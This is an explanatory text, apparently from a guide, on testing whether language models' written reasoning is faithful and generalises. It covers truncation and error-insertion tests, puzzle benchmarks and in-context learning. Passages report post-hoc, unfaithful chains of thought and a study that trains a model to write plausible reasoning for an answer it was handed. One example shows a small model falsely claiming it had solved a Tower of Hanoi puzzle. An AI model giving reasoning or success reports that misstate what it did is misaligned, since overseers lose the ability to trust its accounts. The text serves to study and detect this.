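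In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 chains of thought for each question from a 175-billion-parameter chat model. They cut each chain short after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what remained. If a shortened chain led to the same answer as the full one, the missing sentences had not changed the answer.

The table shows four of their eight multiple-choice tasks. The "cut short" column gives the share of answers that changed when the chain was cut short, averaged over the cutting points. The next column gives the same measure for chains with an inserted error. Higher numbers mean the answer depended more on the chain.

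| Task | Cut short | Error inserted | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On ARC Easy, the model almost always gave the same answer without a chain as with one. The LogiQA result shows that answers can depend on the chain without becoming much more accurate. The chain changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have spoiled nearly as many answers as it corrected.

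An answer that is settled early in the chain suggests post-hoc reasoning, but the first few sentences may have been enough to reach it, and the rest may have checked it. The model may also be able to answer directly but still take its answer from the written steps in the full run. When a model is made to answer halfway through a chain, some answers may change because the format is unusual, rather than because the remaining reasoning is missing.

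In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They forced the models to answer at successive points in the chain. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict the final answer. A separate language model read the chain so far and reported whether the chain had indicated an answer yet.

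On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, well before the text indicated an answer. On the hardest GPQA questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. The researchers measured how differently the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose along the chain, where zero means they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The gap between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

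Stopping a chain once the probe's confidence was high cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy, so much of the text on easy questions was unnecessary for the answer. But some of the long reasoning was genuine, since backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe also showed a large shift in the model's expected answer.

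### Inserting an error

To test whether a model's written reasoning produces its answer, Lanham and colleagues had another model insert a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning. The original model then continued from the mistake and gave a final answer. In one multiple-choice problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. After the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

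If the answer stays the same after a serious error is inserted into the written reasoning, the model may have ignored that reasoning. It may also have corrected the error later in the text, or the error may not have mattered to the result. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) adds that a model with high initial confidence may do better to return to its first belief than to follow a faulty step. Reading the text after the error helps distinguish these cases, because a correction is often visible there.

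A changed answer needs a control too, because the model writes the rest of the chain afresh and could reach a different answer by chance. The evaluator should also let the model continue from the unedited sentence and count how often the answer changes.

The result is more informative when the error implies a particular wrong answer. In the earlier example of five cups, the correct row after the second swap is B E C D A, and A is in position 3 after the last swap. If the evaluator changes that row to B E A D C, the remaining swaps take A to position 4. A model that relies on the written rows should then answer 4, while one that ignores them or recalculates should answer 3. Any other answer suggests that the model did neither correctly.

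### Rewording the chain

A chain might help through something other than its apparent meaning, such as information the model encodes in punctuation or word choice. To test this, Lanham and colleagues had a model paraphrase the beginning of each chain without seeing the question. The original model then finished the chain and answered. The researchers did not paraphrase the ending because it almost always states the answer.

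Accuracy stayed close to its original level on almost all tasks when the chain was paraphrased, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. But accuracy would also stay the same if the model ignored the chain, so the result is weaker evidence on a task like ARC Easy, where cutting the chain had almost no effect, than on AQuA, where cutting it had a larger effect. If accuracy had fallen, the evaluator would have had to check whether the paraphrase had left out a number or a condition.

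The researchers also replaced chains of thought with dots, using up to as many tokens as the longest chain sampled for the question, and accuracy did not rise. This addresses a limitation of the similar test by Wei and colleagues, whose rows of dots were shorter than a typical written solution.

### Comparing answers with and without a chain

The simplest check is to compare the answer a model gives directly with the one it gives after reasoning. Lanham and colleagues did this with models of different sizes. On seven of eight tasks, written reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, it changed fewer answers when the sums were easier or the model was larger. A model depends less on written reasoning when it can already do the task without it, so a result for one model and task may not hold for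 another.

Post-hoc reasoning would make the two answers agree, but two separate routes can also lead to the same answer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for more direct evidence in reasoning models that decide whether to call a tool. A probe could predict the decision with high confidence before the model finished reasoning, and sometimes before its first reasoning token. When the researchers pushed the model's activations towards the opposite decision, its behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the chain often included a justification for the new choice.

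This is good evidence that an early internal state can shape both the decision and the chain of thought, but it doesn't prove that the chain had no effect on the decision. The early state may be only a tentative preference that later steps can overturn, and an intervention that changes the chain could affect the decision through what the model then writes.

### What training improves in an agent

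Developers often train agents on examples that contain reasoning followed by an action. If the agent then succeeds more often, it may have become better at reasoning its way to an action, or better at choosing the action directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* by comparing two kinds of action. The agent produces a "CoT action" after writing out its reasoning. To get a "prompt action", they began the agent's response with the tag that opens an action, so that it wrote no reasoning first.

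The researchers trained a Llama model and Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. The agents worked in ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation), ScienceWorld (simulated school science experiments) and BFCL (calls to software functions). Some models learned by imitating successful runs from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and others by reinforcement learning. The researchers tested saved versions of each model, called checkpoints, as training progressed.

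Prompt actions and CoT actions both improved during training, and CoT actions maintained a roughly constant lead, including on types of task that the researchers had kept out of training. To check that this result was not due to chance events later in a long task, they had GPT-5.4 compare the two actions in the same situation. Its preference for CoT actions was stable across checkpoints, and its judgments matched human judgments in 93 of 100 cases.

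Suppose that before training, an agent's success rate is 30% without a chain of thought and 40% with one, and that after training the rates are 60% and 70%. Training has raised the success rate by 30 percentage points with or without a chain, and writing a chain adds 10 points both before and after training.

Reasoning can improve somewhat even when the chain's lead stays flat. In these figures, the chain removes a net 10 failures per 100 tasks both before and after training, but that is 14% of the 70 failures before training and 25% of the 40 afterwards. Prompt actions may also improve partly because training makes the model familiar with the action tag and the available actions. Liu and colleagues accept that their results do not settle whether the models' underlying reasoning ability improved.

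They then replaced the model's chain of thought with one from another prompt that led to a different action. Later checkpoints more often kept the action that the original prompt implied. This suggests that they relied more on the prompt. But the substituted chain described a different situation, so ignoring it was often sensible, and the trend could partly reflect a better ability to recognise irrelevant text.

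One possible cause is the length of an agent's prompt, which contains its instructions, history and latest observations and is usually much longer than its chain of thought. When the researchers traced the training signal from the action back through the text, about 73% of it went to the prompt in ALFWorld, 77% to 79% in ScienceWorld and 83% to 85% in BFCL. These totals partly reflect the prompt's length. On MATH, MedQA and GPQA, where prompts are short, agreement between prompt actions and CoT actions did not rise over training.

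To weaken this direct route, they trained the models only on the reasoning, not the action, in 30% of examples. With reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-weight model's scores on unfamiliar tasks rose from 0.86 to 0.89 in ALFWorld, 0.40 to 0.44 in ScienceWorld and 0.63 to 0.69 in BFCL. The 4-billion-weight model's ALFWorld score rose from 0.44 to 0.52. The scores are averages of three runs with no spread given, so the smaller gains could be noise.

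An agent that acts without first writing out its reasoning can still adapt, because its prompt includes what the environment has returned. The expense agent could read "invalid entry" and a colleague's approved claim, then switch directly to day-first dates. Adaptation therefore doesn't require a chain of thought that describes a change of plan, nor does such a chain prove that the agent adapted.

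### When a chain is incomplete but necessary

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to treating an unmentioned hint as proof of unfaithfulness. A short text cannot record everything that influenced a large calculation, so a chain may omit a real influence and still have helped produce the answer. When they replaced each chain that failed the hint test with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and up to 60% changed among the small models they tested.

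They also sampled many chains per question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. For the professor hint, Google's gemma-3-4b reached almost 90% with 16 chains, which they take as a sign of incompleteness. But if each chain has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but someone who reads a single chain will usually not learn of it.

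Their causal mediation test is better suited to the question. It splits a hint's effect into a direct part and a part that passes through the chain. Let x be the plain question, x_h the hinted one, c and c_h the chains that the model writes for each, and p the probability of the hinted answer:

Direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

Indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose p is 0.10 for the plain question with its own chain. It rises to 0.25 when the evaluator adds the hint but keeps that chain, and to 0.50 when the evaluator gives the plain question the chain written under the hint. The direct effect is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, so much of the hint's influence comes through the chain, even if the chain never mentions the hint.

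With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect above zero for all three small models on all three tasks. When the hint gave the answer in metadata tags, the direct effect was generally larger. One weakness is that the language model they used to detect mentions of the hint had a precision of only 36% and a recall of 31%, although related tests on chains without any of the hint's words gave similar overall results. Another weakness is that a chain may end by naming the hinted answer, which the model could copy, so an evaluator should remove such statements before moving the chain.

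The argument that a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is strongest when the model cannot do the task without written steps, as with a long series of swaps. The model must then use the steps to do the calculation, whatever else it leaves out of them. The hint test can give the same low disclosure rate for reasoning the model needs and reasoning written after the answer is settled, but the tests below should give different results for the two.

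| Test | Chain is incomplete but necessary | Chain is post-hoc |
|---|---|---|
| No chain, or dots of equal length | Accuracy falls to about the level of guessing | Answers mostly stay the same |
| Chain cut short | Answer keeps changing until late in the chain | Answer is settled from the start |
| Error with a predictable result | Model gives the predicted wrong answer | Model keeps its original answer |

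Evaluators can check the tests on a model with a known fault. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training a model on prompts that reveal the correct answer and ask for plausible reasoning to support it. If cutting that model's reasoning short or inserting errors into it often changes its answers, the tests are probably measuring something other than whether its answers depend on its reasoning, such as how the model reacts to unusual text.

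## Testing the reasoning on unfamiliar problems

Written reasoning can raise a model's score and determine its answers, yet work only on problems like those in the model's training data or prompt. Evaluators test for this by changing a problem while keeping the rule that solves it, then measuring how much accuracy falls. Studies from 2024 and 2025 reported steep falls on stacked blocks, letter puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi. Newer models have overcome some of these failures, and other failures now appear only on longer problems.

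### Changing one feature at a time

The evaluator starts with a form of the problem that the model solves reliably, then changes its length, wording, names or format. Each test should change only one of these, because if accuracy fell after two changes, either could be the cause. The evaluator then plots accuracy against distance from the familiar form. For length, the distance is the number of extra steps. Changes to names have no natural unit, but the evaluator can rank them, for example from synonyms to invented words to familiar words used with the wrong meanings.

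As with the cups, accuracy will fall somewhat on longer problems even if the model applies the right rule. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, the expected accuracy on a problem with L steps is pᴸ. The evaluator can estimate p from short problems and check whether accuracy on long ones falls faster than pᴸ.

The choice of horizontal axis also matters. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player can move only one disk at a time and can never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. The table shows how often a model would succeed if it got 99.9% of moves right.

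| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

This looks like a sudden breakdown when plotted against the number of disks, although the error rate per move never changes. Plotting against the number of moves avoids the illusion. In other puzzles, the number of moves grows more slowly with size. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) gives (N + 1)² − 1 moves for Checker Jumping, in which N red and N blue checkers swap sides along a row. For rearranging N blocks, it gives a number of moves proportional to N.

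### A letter rule on longer words

Suppose a prompt demonstrates a rule with two steps. The first step replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. The second step moves the first letter of the result to the end. All the examples are four-letter words, such as LAMP → YNZC → NZCY. The evaluator then asks the model to apply the rule to PLANET.

| Stage | Correct | Typical error |
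|---|---|---|
| Word | PLANET | PLANET |
| After replacing letters | CYNARG | CYNA |
| After moving the first letter | YNARGC | YNAC |

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of error in small models trained only on four-letter strings. The models added or dropped letters to match the length of their training strings. In the table, YNAC is the right answer for PLAN, so the model carried out both operations correctly but on only part of the word. A mistake in one of the operations would look more like CYNBRG → YNBRGC, which has six letters, one of them wrong.

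If the model gets 99% of letter operations right, it should solve 92% of four-letter words (eight operations) and 89% of six-letter words (twelve), so a fall of three points would be unremarkable. If accuracy instead fell almost to zero and the answers all had four letters, that would suggest the model had learned the length of the examples as part of the rule.

To test the other features, the evaluator would go back to four-letter words and rephrase the instruction, rename the two operations or put commas between the letters. With a large model, a shift other than 13 would be better, because a shift of 13 is a well-known internet cipher. Spaces between the letters also help, since a single token can contain several letters.

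### Other explanations for a fall

The familiar version of a problem may have been in the training data along with its answer. If the model recalled that answer, a lower score on a new version shows only that it could no longer do so. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible case from an American mathematics competition, in which models scored lower on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, while human contestants scored higher. Generating new problems at every distance from the familiar form, including the familiar form itself, reduces this risk.

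Long answers can also exceed output limits. At ten tokens per move, a list of moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13. A model limited to 64,000 tokens cannot finish the second list, however well it reasons. The evaluator should record both whether the answer was complete and where the first error occurred, because an error at move 40 was not caused by a limit that the model would reach at move 6,400.

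Some puzzles generated by a formula have no solution. A conventional search program can check whether each one is solvable before the test. If the evaluator wants to include unsolvable puzzles, the grader has to accept "impossible" as the right answer for them.

Graders make mistakes. They may reject a correct solution because of a missing bracket, mark a valid plan wrong because it is longer than the shortest one, or accept a wrong answer. Running the grader on solutions already known to be right or wrong will catch many of these mistakes, and reading a sample of the answers it marked wrong will catch more.

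### Demonstrations with stacked blocks

Blocksworld is a standard planning problem in which a solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one uncovered block at a time. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) used it to test whether worked examples teach a model a general procedure. They wrote several chain-of-thought prompts, from very general to very specific.

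The most general prompt was "let's think step by step". The next, a "progression proof", explained why each action was legal and what it changed, a format that suits any planning problem. The third demonstrated a method for any Blocksworld problem, which is to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks. The fourth covered only problems that start with every block on the table and end with one stack. The narrowest prompt was for stacks in alphabetical order.

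The researchers tested the first four on 261 table-to-one-stack problems. The goal stacks had 3 to 20 blocks, while the stacks in the examples had 2 or 3.

| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples or reasoning prompt | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Progression proof | 15.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Method for all of Blocksworld | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
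| Method for one stack only | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

In tests by Stechly and colleagues, the general chain-of-thought method raised accuracy by at least 18 points on every model, and on Claude 3 Opus it beat the specific method by almost 13 points. These results are more favorable to the general method than their conclusion that chain-of-thought helps only when the examples are very specific to the problem.

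The results by stack height are better evidence for their conclusion. Accuracy dropped sharply as the goal stacks grew taller than those in the examples, whichever prompt the researchers used. Yet the procedure of finding the bottom block and then adding the others in order is the same for twenty blocks as for three, and planning software solved every problem.

They also extended some of the tasks that had made chain-of-thought famous. On the coin-flip test, GPT-4 Turbo with worked examples solved every problem of up to four steps and stayed above 90% accuracy until about 31 steps. When the task was to join the last letters of a list of words, worked examples raised average accuracy from 10% to 51%, but the benefit vanished on longer lists, where the model tended to give the right letters in the wrong order or number. Average accuracy with worked examples fell to 27% when the model had to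 join the last vowels instead.

In a third task, models simplified nested arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result was a single digit. There are only 118 possible one-step sums, and all five models tested got every one right, but GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions. Stechly and colleagues infer that accumulated errors cannot explain the failure. This goes too far, because each step in a long expression also requires finding the innermost brackets and copying everything else correctly, and the test of isolated sums didn't measure either skill.

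### Small models trained from scratch

Nobody outside the developer knows exactly which problems are familiar to a commercial model. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own models, with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights, on only letter puzzles. The main operations were the two in the PLANET example. The researchers trained the models to write the intermediate string before the answer, so they could grade both.

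The models got the whole chain right every time on combinations of operations seen in training, but 0.01% of the time on a new combination of operations they had seen separately. In one such test, they had practised every pair of operations except replacing the letters twice. They wrote a correct intermediate string on every problem but almost always followed it with a wrong answer.

In another test, models reached right answers through wrong reasoning. The researchers trained them to replace the letters of a string and then move the first letter to the end, and asked them to do the steps in the opposite order. The models kept to the trained order, so the intermediate string was always wrong, but the final answer was always right because these two steps give the same result in either order. For example, moving the first letter of LAMP gives AMPL, and replacing the letters then gives NZCY,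 the same answer as replacing them first. When the researchers paired moving the first letter with reversing the string, where order does matter, every answer was wrong.

Performance was just as fragile when the length of the problem changed. Models trained on four letters failed on three and on five, and models trained on one number of operations failed on others. Changing the format also lowered accuracy, most of all when the researchers inserted a meaningless token. Deleting a letter had an effect too, but that changes the problem as well as its format.

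The models quickly learned to handle the new combination and recovered much of their lost performance after fine-tuning on data in which only about 15 examples in 100,000 used it. This fits the view that they needed to see a pattern before they could use it. It also shows that what they had already learned was close to what the new task required.

Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem. If B is the largest possible loss on any problem (a measure of error), the expected loss on test problems is, with high probability, at most

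training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows.

Here Δ measures how much the training and test problems differ, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Sets of four-letter and six-letter words don't overlap, so Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B. But the loss can never exceed B anyway, so the theorem is consistent with failure on the most interesting tests but doesn't predict it. A model that had learned the true rule would have no loss on them.

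These experiments show that a model can get perfect scores and produce tidy intermediate steps without learning the general rule. They also show which errors to look for in larger models, but not how often larger models make them. A commercial model is trained on text of many lengths, several ciphers and countless descriptions of procedures, whereas a small model trained only on four-letter strings has little evidence in its training data that length is irrelevant. Increasing the small model to 3 billion weights does not make that data more varied.

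Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on the puzzles and found similar trends. That makes the result more general, though intensive training on one narrow format may have taught the models to expect that format. A better test for a large model is to explain the rule in a prompt, without fine-tuning, and vary the length of the words.

### Longer puzzles and the dispute over collapse

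Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested early reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, Blocks World and River Crossing. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator.

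On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, although most had plenty of their token allowance left. When given the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, they still failed at about the same size.

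Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected to the experiment. The graders had counted models as failing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution. The longest Tower of Hanoi solutions could not fit within the output limit, and some models wrote that they were cutting the list short. When Lawsen asked for a program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

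In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The main result still held, because the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where a solution needs at most about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts that most of them collapsed well before the limit. River Crossing was already too hard for the models at three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

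Models might still choose to stop early, as Lawsen suggests, but that would not explain illegal moves. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. If models made an error about once in 40 moves whatever the size of the puzzle, they would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about 46% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. The error rate per move therefore seems to have risen with the size of the puzzle, so a fixed error rate is not enough to explain the collapse.

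The team also ran DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, and it still collapsed at eight disks. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but not accumulated errors, because a model that always picks its most probable token can still pick a wrong one.

Lawsen's programs show that the models could state the rule compactly, but the models may have recalled the code, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. Writing the program is also a different ability from carrying out hundreds of moves. An agent that can run code may only need to write the program, but it would still have to carry out the steps itself in a task where it can't write a program in advance.

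### What newer models can do

Newer models have largely overcome the failure on renamed planning problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports tests on problems from an international planning competition, both in their standard form and with obfuscated names. GPT-4.1 solved 20 standard problems and none of the obfuscated ones, while GPT-5 solved 205 standard and 152 obfuscated. The gap was modest for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the valid plans from the newest models had more than 200 steps.

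Google's models also did well in other tests. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on a set of planning tasks that includes a renamed Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 did much worse on the same tasks unless it worked within a scaffold built for planning. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro's plans were close to the shortest possible, both in Blocksworld and in a version disguised as an abstract graph problem.

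Renaming still made the problems harder. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less accuracy but wrote far more reasoning, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. This differs from the earlier finding that models write less as they approach failure, although that test lengthened problems rather than renaming them.

Models still struggle with longer problems. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. The average pass rate fell at every level, most steeply between the third and fourth. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 got through the fourth level. On Checker Jumping, GPT-5 Pro reached a higher level than the others before failing. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro had little trouble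 with River Crossing, which earlier models had failed at three pairs.

The exact points of collapse in this study are uncertain because any formatting error counted as a failure and the researchers did not raise the token allowance for harder puzzles. Only Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro solved the easiest Sudokus. The other four models failed them, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which did well on other logic puzzles, so the required 81-character answer may be part of the problem. The published checking procedure for Checker Jumping was also too lenient, because it accepts a jump over a checker of either colour, while the rules allow jumps only over the opposite colour.

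Utsho and colleagues argue that the performance of a model using a real algorithm would decline gradually, so a sudden collapse indicates shallow pattern matching. The 99.9% example shows why that inference is unreliable for the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk doubles the work. They also found that success on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others, which is more informative. For instance, DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube level, but it often failed to produce a complete answer on other puzzles.

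Small models still make the older errors. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes Qwen3-4B attempting a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi with its reasoning mode off. The model made its first illegal move at move 23, continued, and reported at move 63 that all the disks had arrived. The shortest solution takes 63 moves for six disks and 127 for seven.

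## Testing whether examples in the prompt teach the model anything new

Solved examples in a prompt may teach a model a new task or only cue one it learned in training, a distinction that *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) also makes. Evaluators can test which is happening by changing the labels (the answers given in the examples) and checking whether the model's own answers change with them.

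### Recognising a task or learning a mapping

Suppose the office agent has to sort receipts into "travel" and "meals", and its prompt contains four correctly labelled receipts. The examples show that each answer is one word, that only two words are allowed, that the inputs are receipts, and which word each receipt gets. The last of these is the mapping from inputs to answers, and the model already learned in training that a taxi ride is travel. If the company instead labelled receipts "K" or "Q" depending on whether the total ended in an odd digit, the model would have to learn the mapping from the examples.

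| Test | What the evaluator does | If the model only recognises the task | If the model learns the mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Labels each example at random | Accuracy barely falls | Accuracy falls towards guessing |
| Flipped labels | Swaps "travel" and "meals" in every example | Model gives the usual labels | Model gives the swapped labels |
| Invented rule | Labels the examples by a made-up rule | Accuracy stays near guessing | Accuracy rises above guessing |
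| More examples | Adds correctly labelled pairs | Accuracy levels off early | Accuracy rises until the rule is clear |

The random-label test measures how much of the examples' benefit depends on correct labels. If the agent scores 60% with no examples, 90% with correct labels and 86% with random ones, the correctly labeled examples add 30 points, and 26 of those don't depend on correct labels. With two categories, though, random labels are right about half the time, so the prompt still contains some information about how inputs map to labels. A stricter control pairs every input with a wrong label.

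Min and colleagues ran the random-label test in 2022. According to *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025), random labels did not dramatically reduce performance, which supported the view that examples help a model retrieve abilities from training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues found that the result depends on model size and that larger models do start to learn from switched labels. Both findings are now dated, but they show why an evaluator should not assume that one model's label-test result holds for another.

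Flipped labels are also a limited test because "give the opposite answer" is itself a simple, familiar task. A model that follows the swapped labels has used them but may not have learned anything new. If a model keeps the usual labels instead, it may have noticed the swap and treated it as a mistake. Evaluators can make this less likely by stating in the prompt that the labels are correct.

### What a rising curve means

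Accuracy often rises as examples are added to the prompt, but part of the rise may come from the model learning which answers are allowed. Suppose a model can tell travel receipts from meal receipts 80% of the time, but half its replies use a word that isn't an allowed label, such as "transport", so it scores 40%. If a few examples stop it from using other words, its score rises to 80%, although it is no better at telling the receipts apart.

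*Is attention required for ICL?* (2023) reports a likely case of this. Models had to complete short texts about a person's mood, such as one in which Lilly has scraped her knee. With ordinary labels, more examples improved accuracy, but the gains soon levelled off. The paper attributes the improvement to models shifting probability from other words to the two allowed answers, rather than learning how texts map to labels.

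Mismatching the inputs and answers in the examples tests whether a model learns from the pairing, because the model sees the same answers without the mapping. *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (2026) used this control, which it calls "deranged", on 100 tasks and one model for each of six kinds of data. Accuracy rose with correct pairs for every kind of data and stayed much flatter with mismatched ones. Accuracy with mismatched pairs was still usually above zero, because some tasks require only the right sort of output, such as always giving the same constant. The difference in accuracy between correct and mismatched pairs is therefore a better measure of learning from the pairing than either accuracy alone.

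Invented labels are another safeguard, but they don't guarantee that the task is new. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* that models could learn unseen abstract labels only when the test involved no shift in distribution. They concluded that this ability may not be evidence of learning new tasks. In the receipts example, labelling taxis "K" and lunches "Q" only renames the categories. Labels based on the last digit of the total would give the agent a new rule to learn.

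### Copying an earlier pattern

The simplest account of how examples affect a fixed model involves induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. An attention layer lets the model combine information from different positions in its context, using several units called heads that work in parallel. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

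Suppose the context reads "zorp K, mib Q, zorp" and the model has to predict the next token. One attention head first adds a record of the preceding token to each position, so the position of "K" records that "zorp" came before it. At the last "zorp", the induction head attends to the position with that record and copies "K" as the next token.

This mechanism can use a pairing that never occurred in training, so it does more than retrieve a stored fact. But exact copying doesn't work for an input that isn't in the examples. To label a new receipt, the model needs either a looser match that treats "cab" as similar to "taxi" or a rule that covers both.

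Models can learn both to copy answers and to use more general strategies. Todd et al. (2026), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained transformers on problems whose symbols had no fixed meaning, so the models had to work out from the context what each symbol meant. One attention head specialised in copying answers. The models also learned to recognise the identity element (the one that leaves others unchanged, like 0 in addition) and to rule out answers by tracking which symbols belonged to the same group.

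### Choosing among familiar tasks

Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning is Bayesian inference, in which a model starts with some tasks more probable than others and revises those probabilities with each example it reads. According to Dherin and colleagues' summary of this argument, examples only condition the model in this way, and it does not truly learn from them.

*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) assumes a finite set of tasks, each of which generates its own kind of data and has a starting probability above zero. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a task given the examples is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by the probability that the task would produce those examples.

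Suppose a model assigns probabilities to three rules, with 50% for "double the number", 40% for "add one" and 10% for "raise 2 to the power of the number". The pair (1, 2) fits all three, so the probabilities don't change. The pair (2, 4) rules out "add one", which raises doubling to 50/60, or 83%, and the power rule to 17%. For the input 3, the model should now favour 6 over 8. A third pair, (3, 6), would rule out the power rule and leave only doubling.

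On this account, examples can quickly move a model to a task already in its set, but never to one outside it. Invented rules therefore test the account better than flipped labels do, because a model could follow flipped labels using a task already in its set. Suppose a model initially assigns normal labelling 999 times the probability of flipped labelling, and assigns a 1-in-20 chance to a wrong label under either. Each example with a flipped label multiplies the odds in favour of flipped labelling by 0.95/0.05 = 19. After two such examples, the model still gives normal labelling about 2.8 times the probability of flipped labelling, but after three, it gives flipped labelling about 6.9 times the probability of normal labelling.

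It is hard to say what the set contains. If it includes every rule the model can build from familiar parts, a "familiar" task may be one that nobody has ever written down. The account is then hard to distinguish from learning, unless the researcher fixes the set in advance.

### Attention as a step of gradient descent

Another account compares in-context learning to ordinary training. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. According to Dherin and colleagues, von Oswald and colleagues showed that transformers with a simplified form of attention, trained to learn from examples in context, come to perform updates analogous to gradient descent.

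A small case shows how attention could do this. Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the model y = wx, with a starting weight w = 0 and a step size of 0.2. Half the summed squared error is

L(w) = ½[(1w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²]

and its slope is

dL/dw = 1(1w − 2) + 2(2w − 4).

At w = 0 the slope is −2 − 8 = −10. One step therefore gives w = 0 − 0.2 × (−10) = 2, and the prediction for the input 3 is 2 × 3 = 6.

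Linear attention gets the same answer without a weight w. Ordinary attention scores how well each earlier item matches the current one, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted sum. Linear attention skips the conversion. If the match score is the product of the example's input and the new input, and the sum runs over the examples' outputs, the result for the input 3 is

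0.2 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6.

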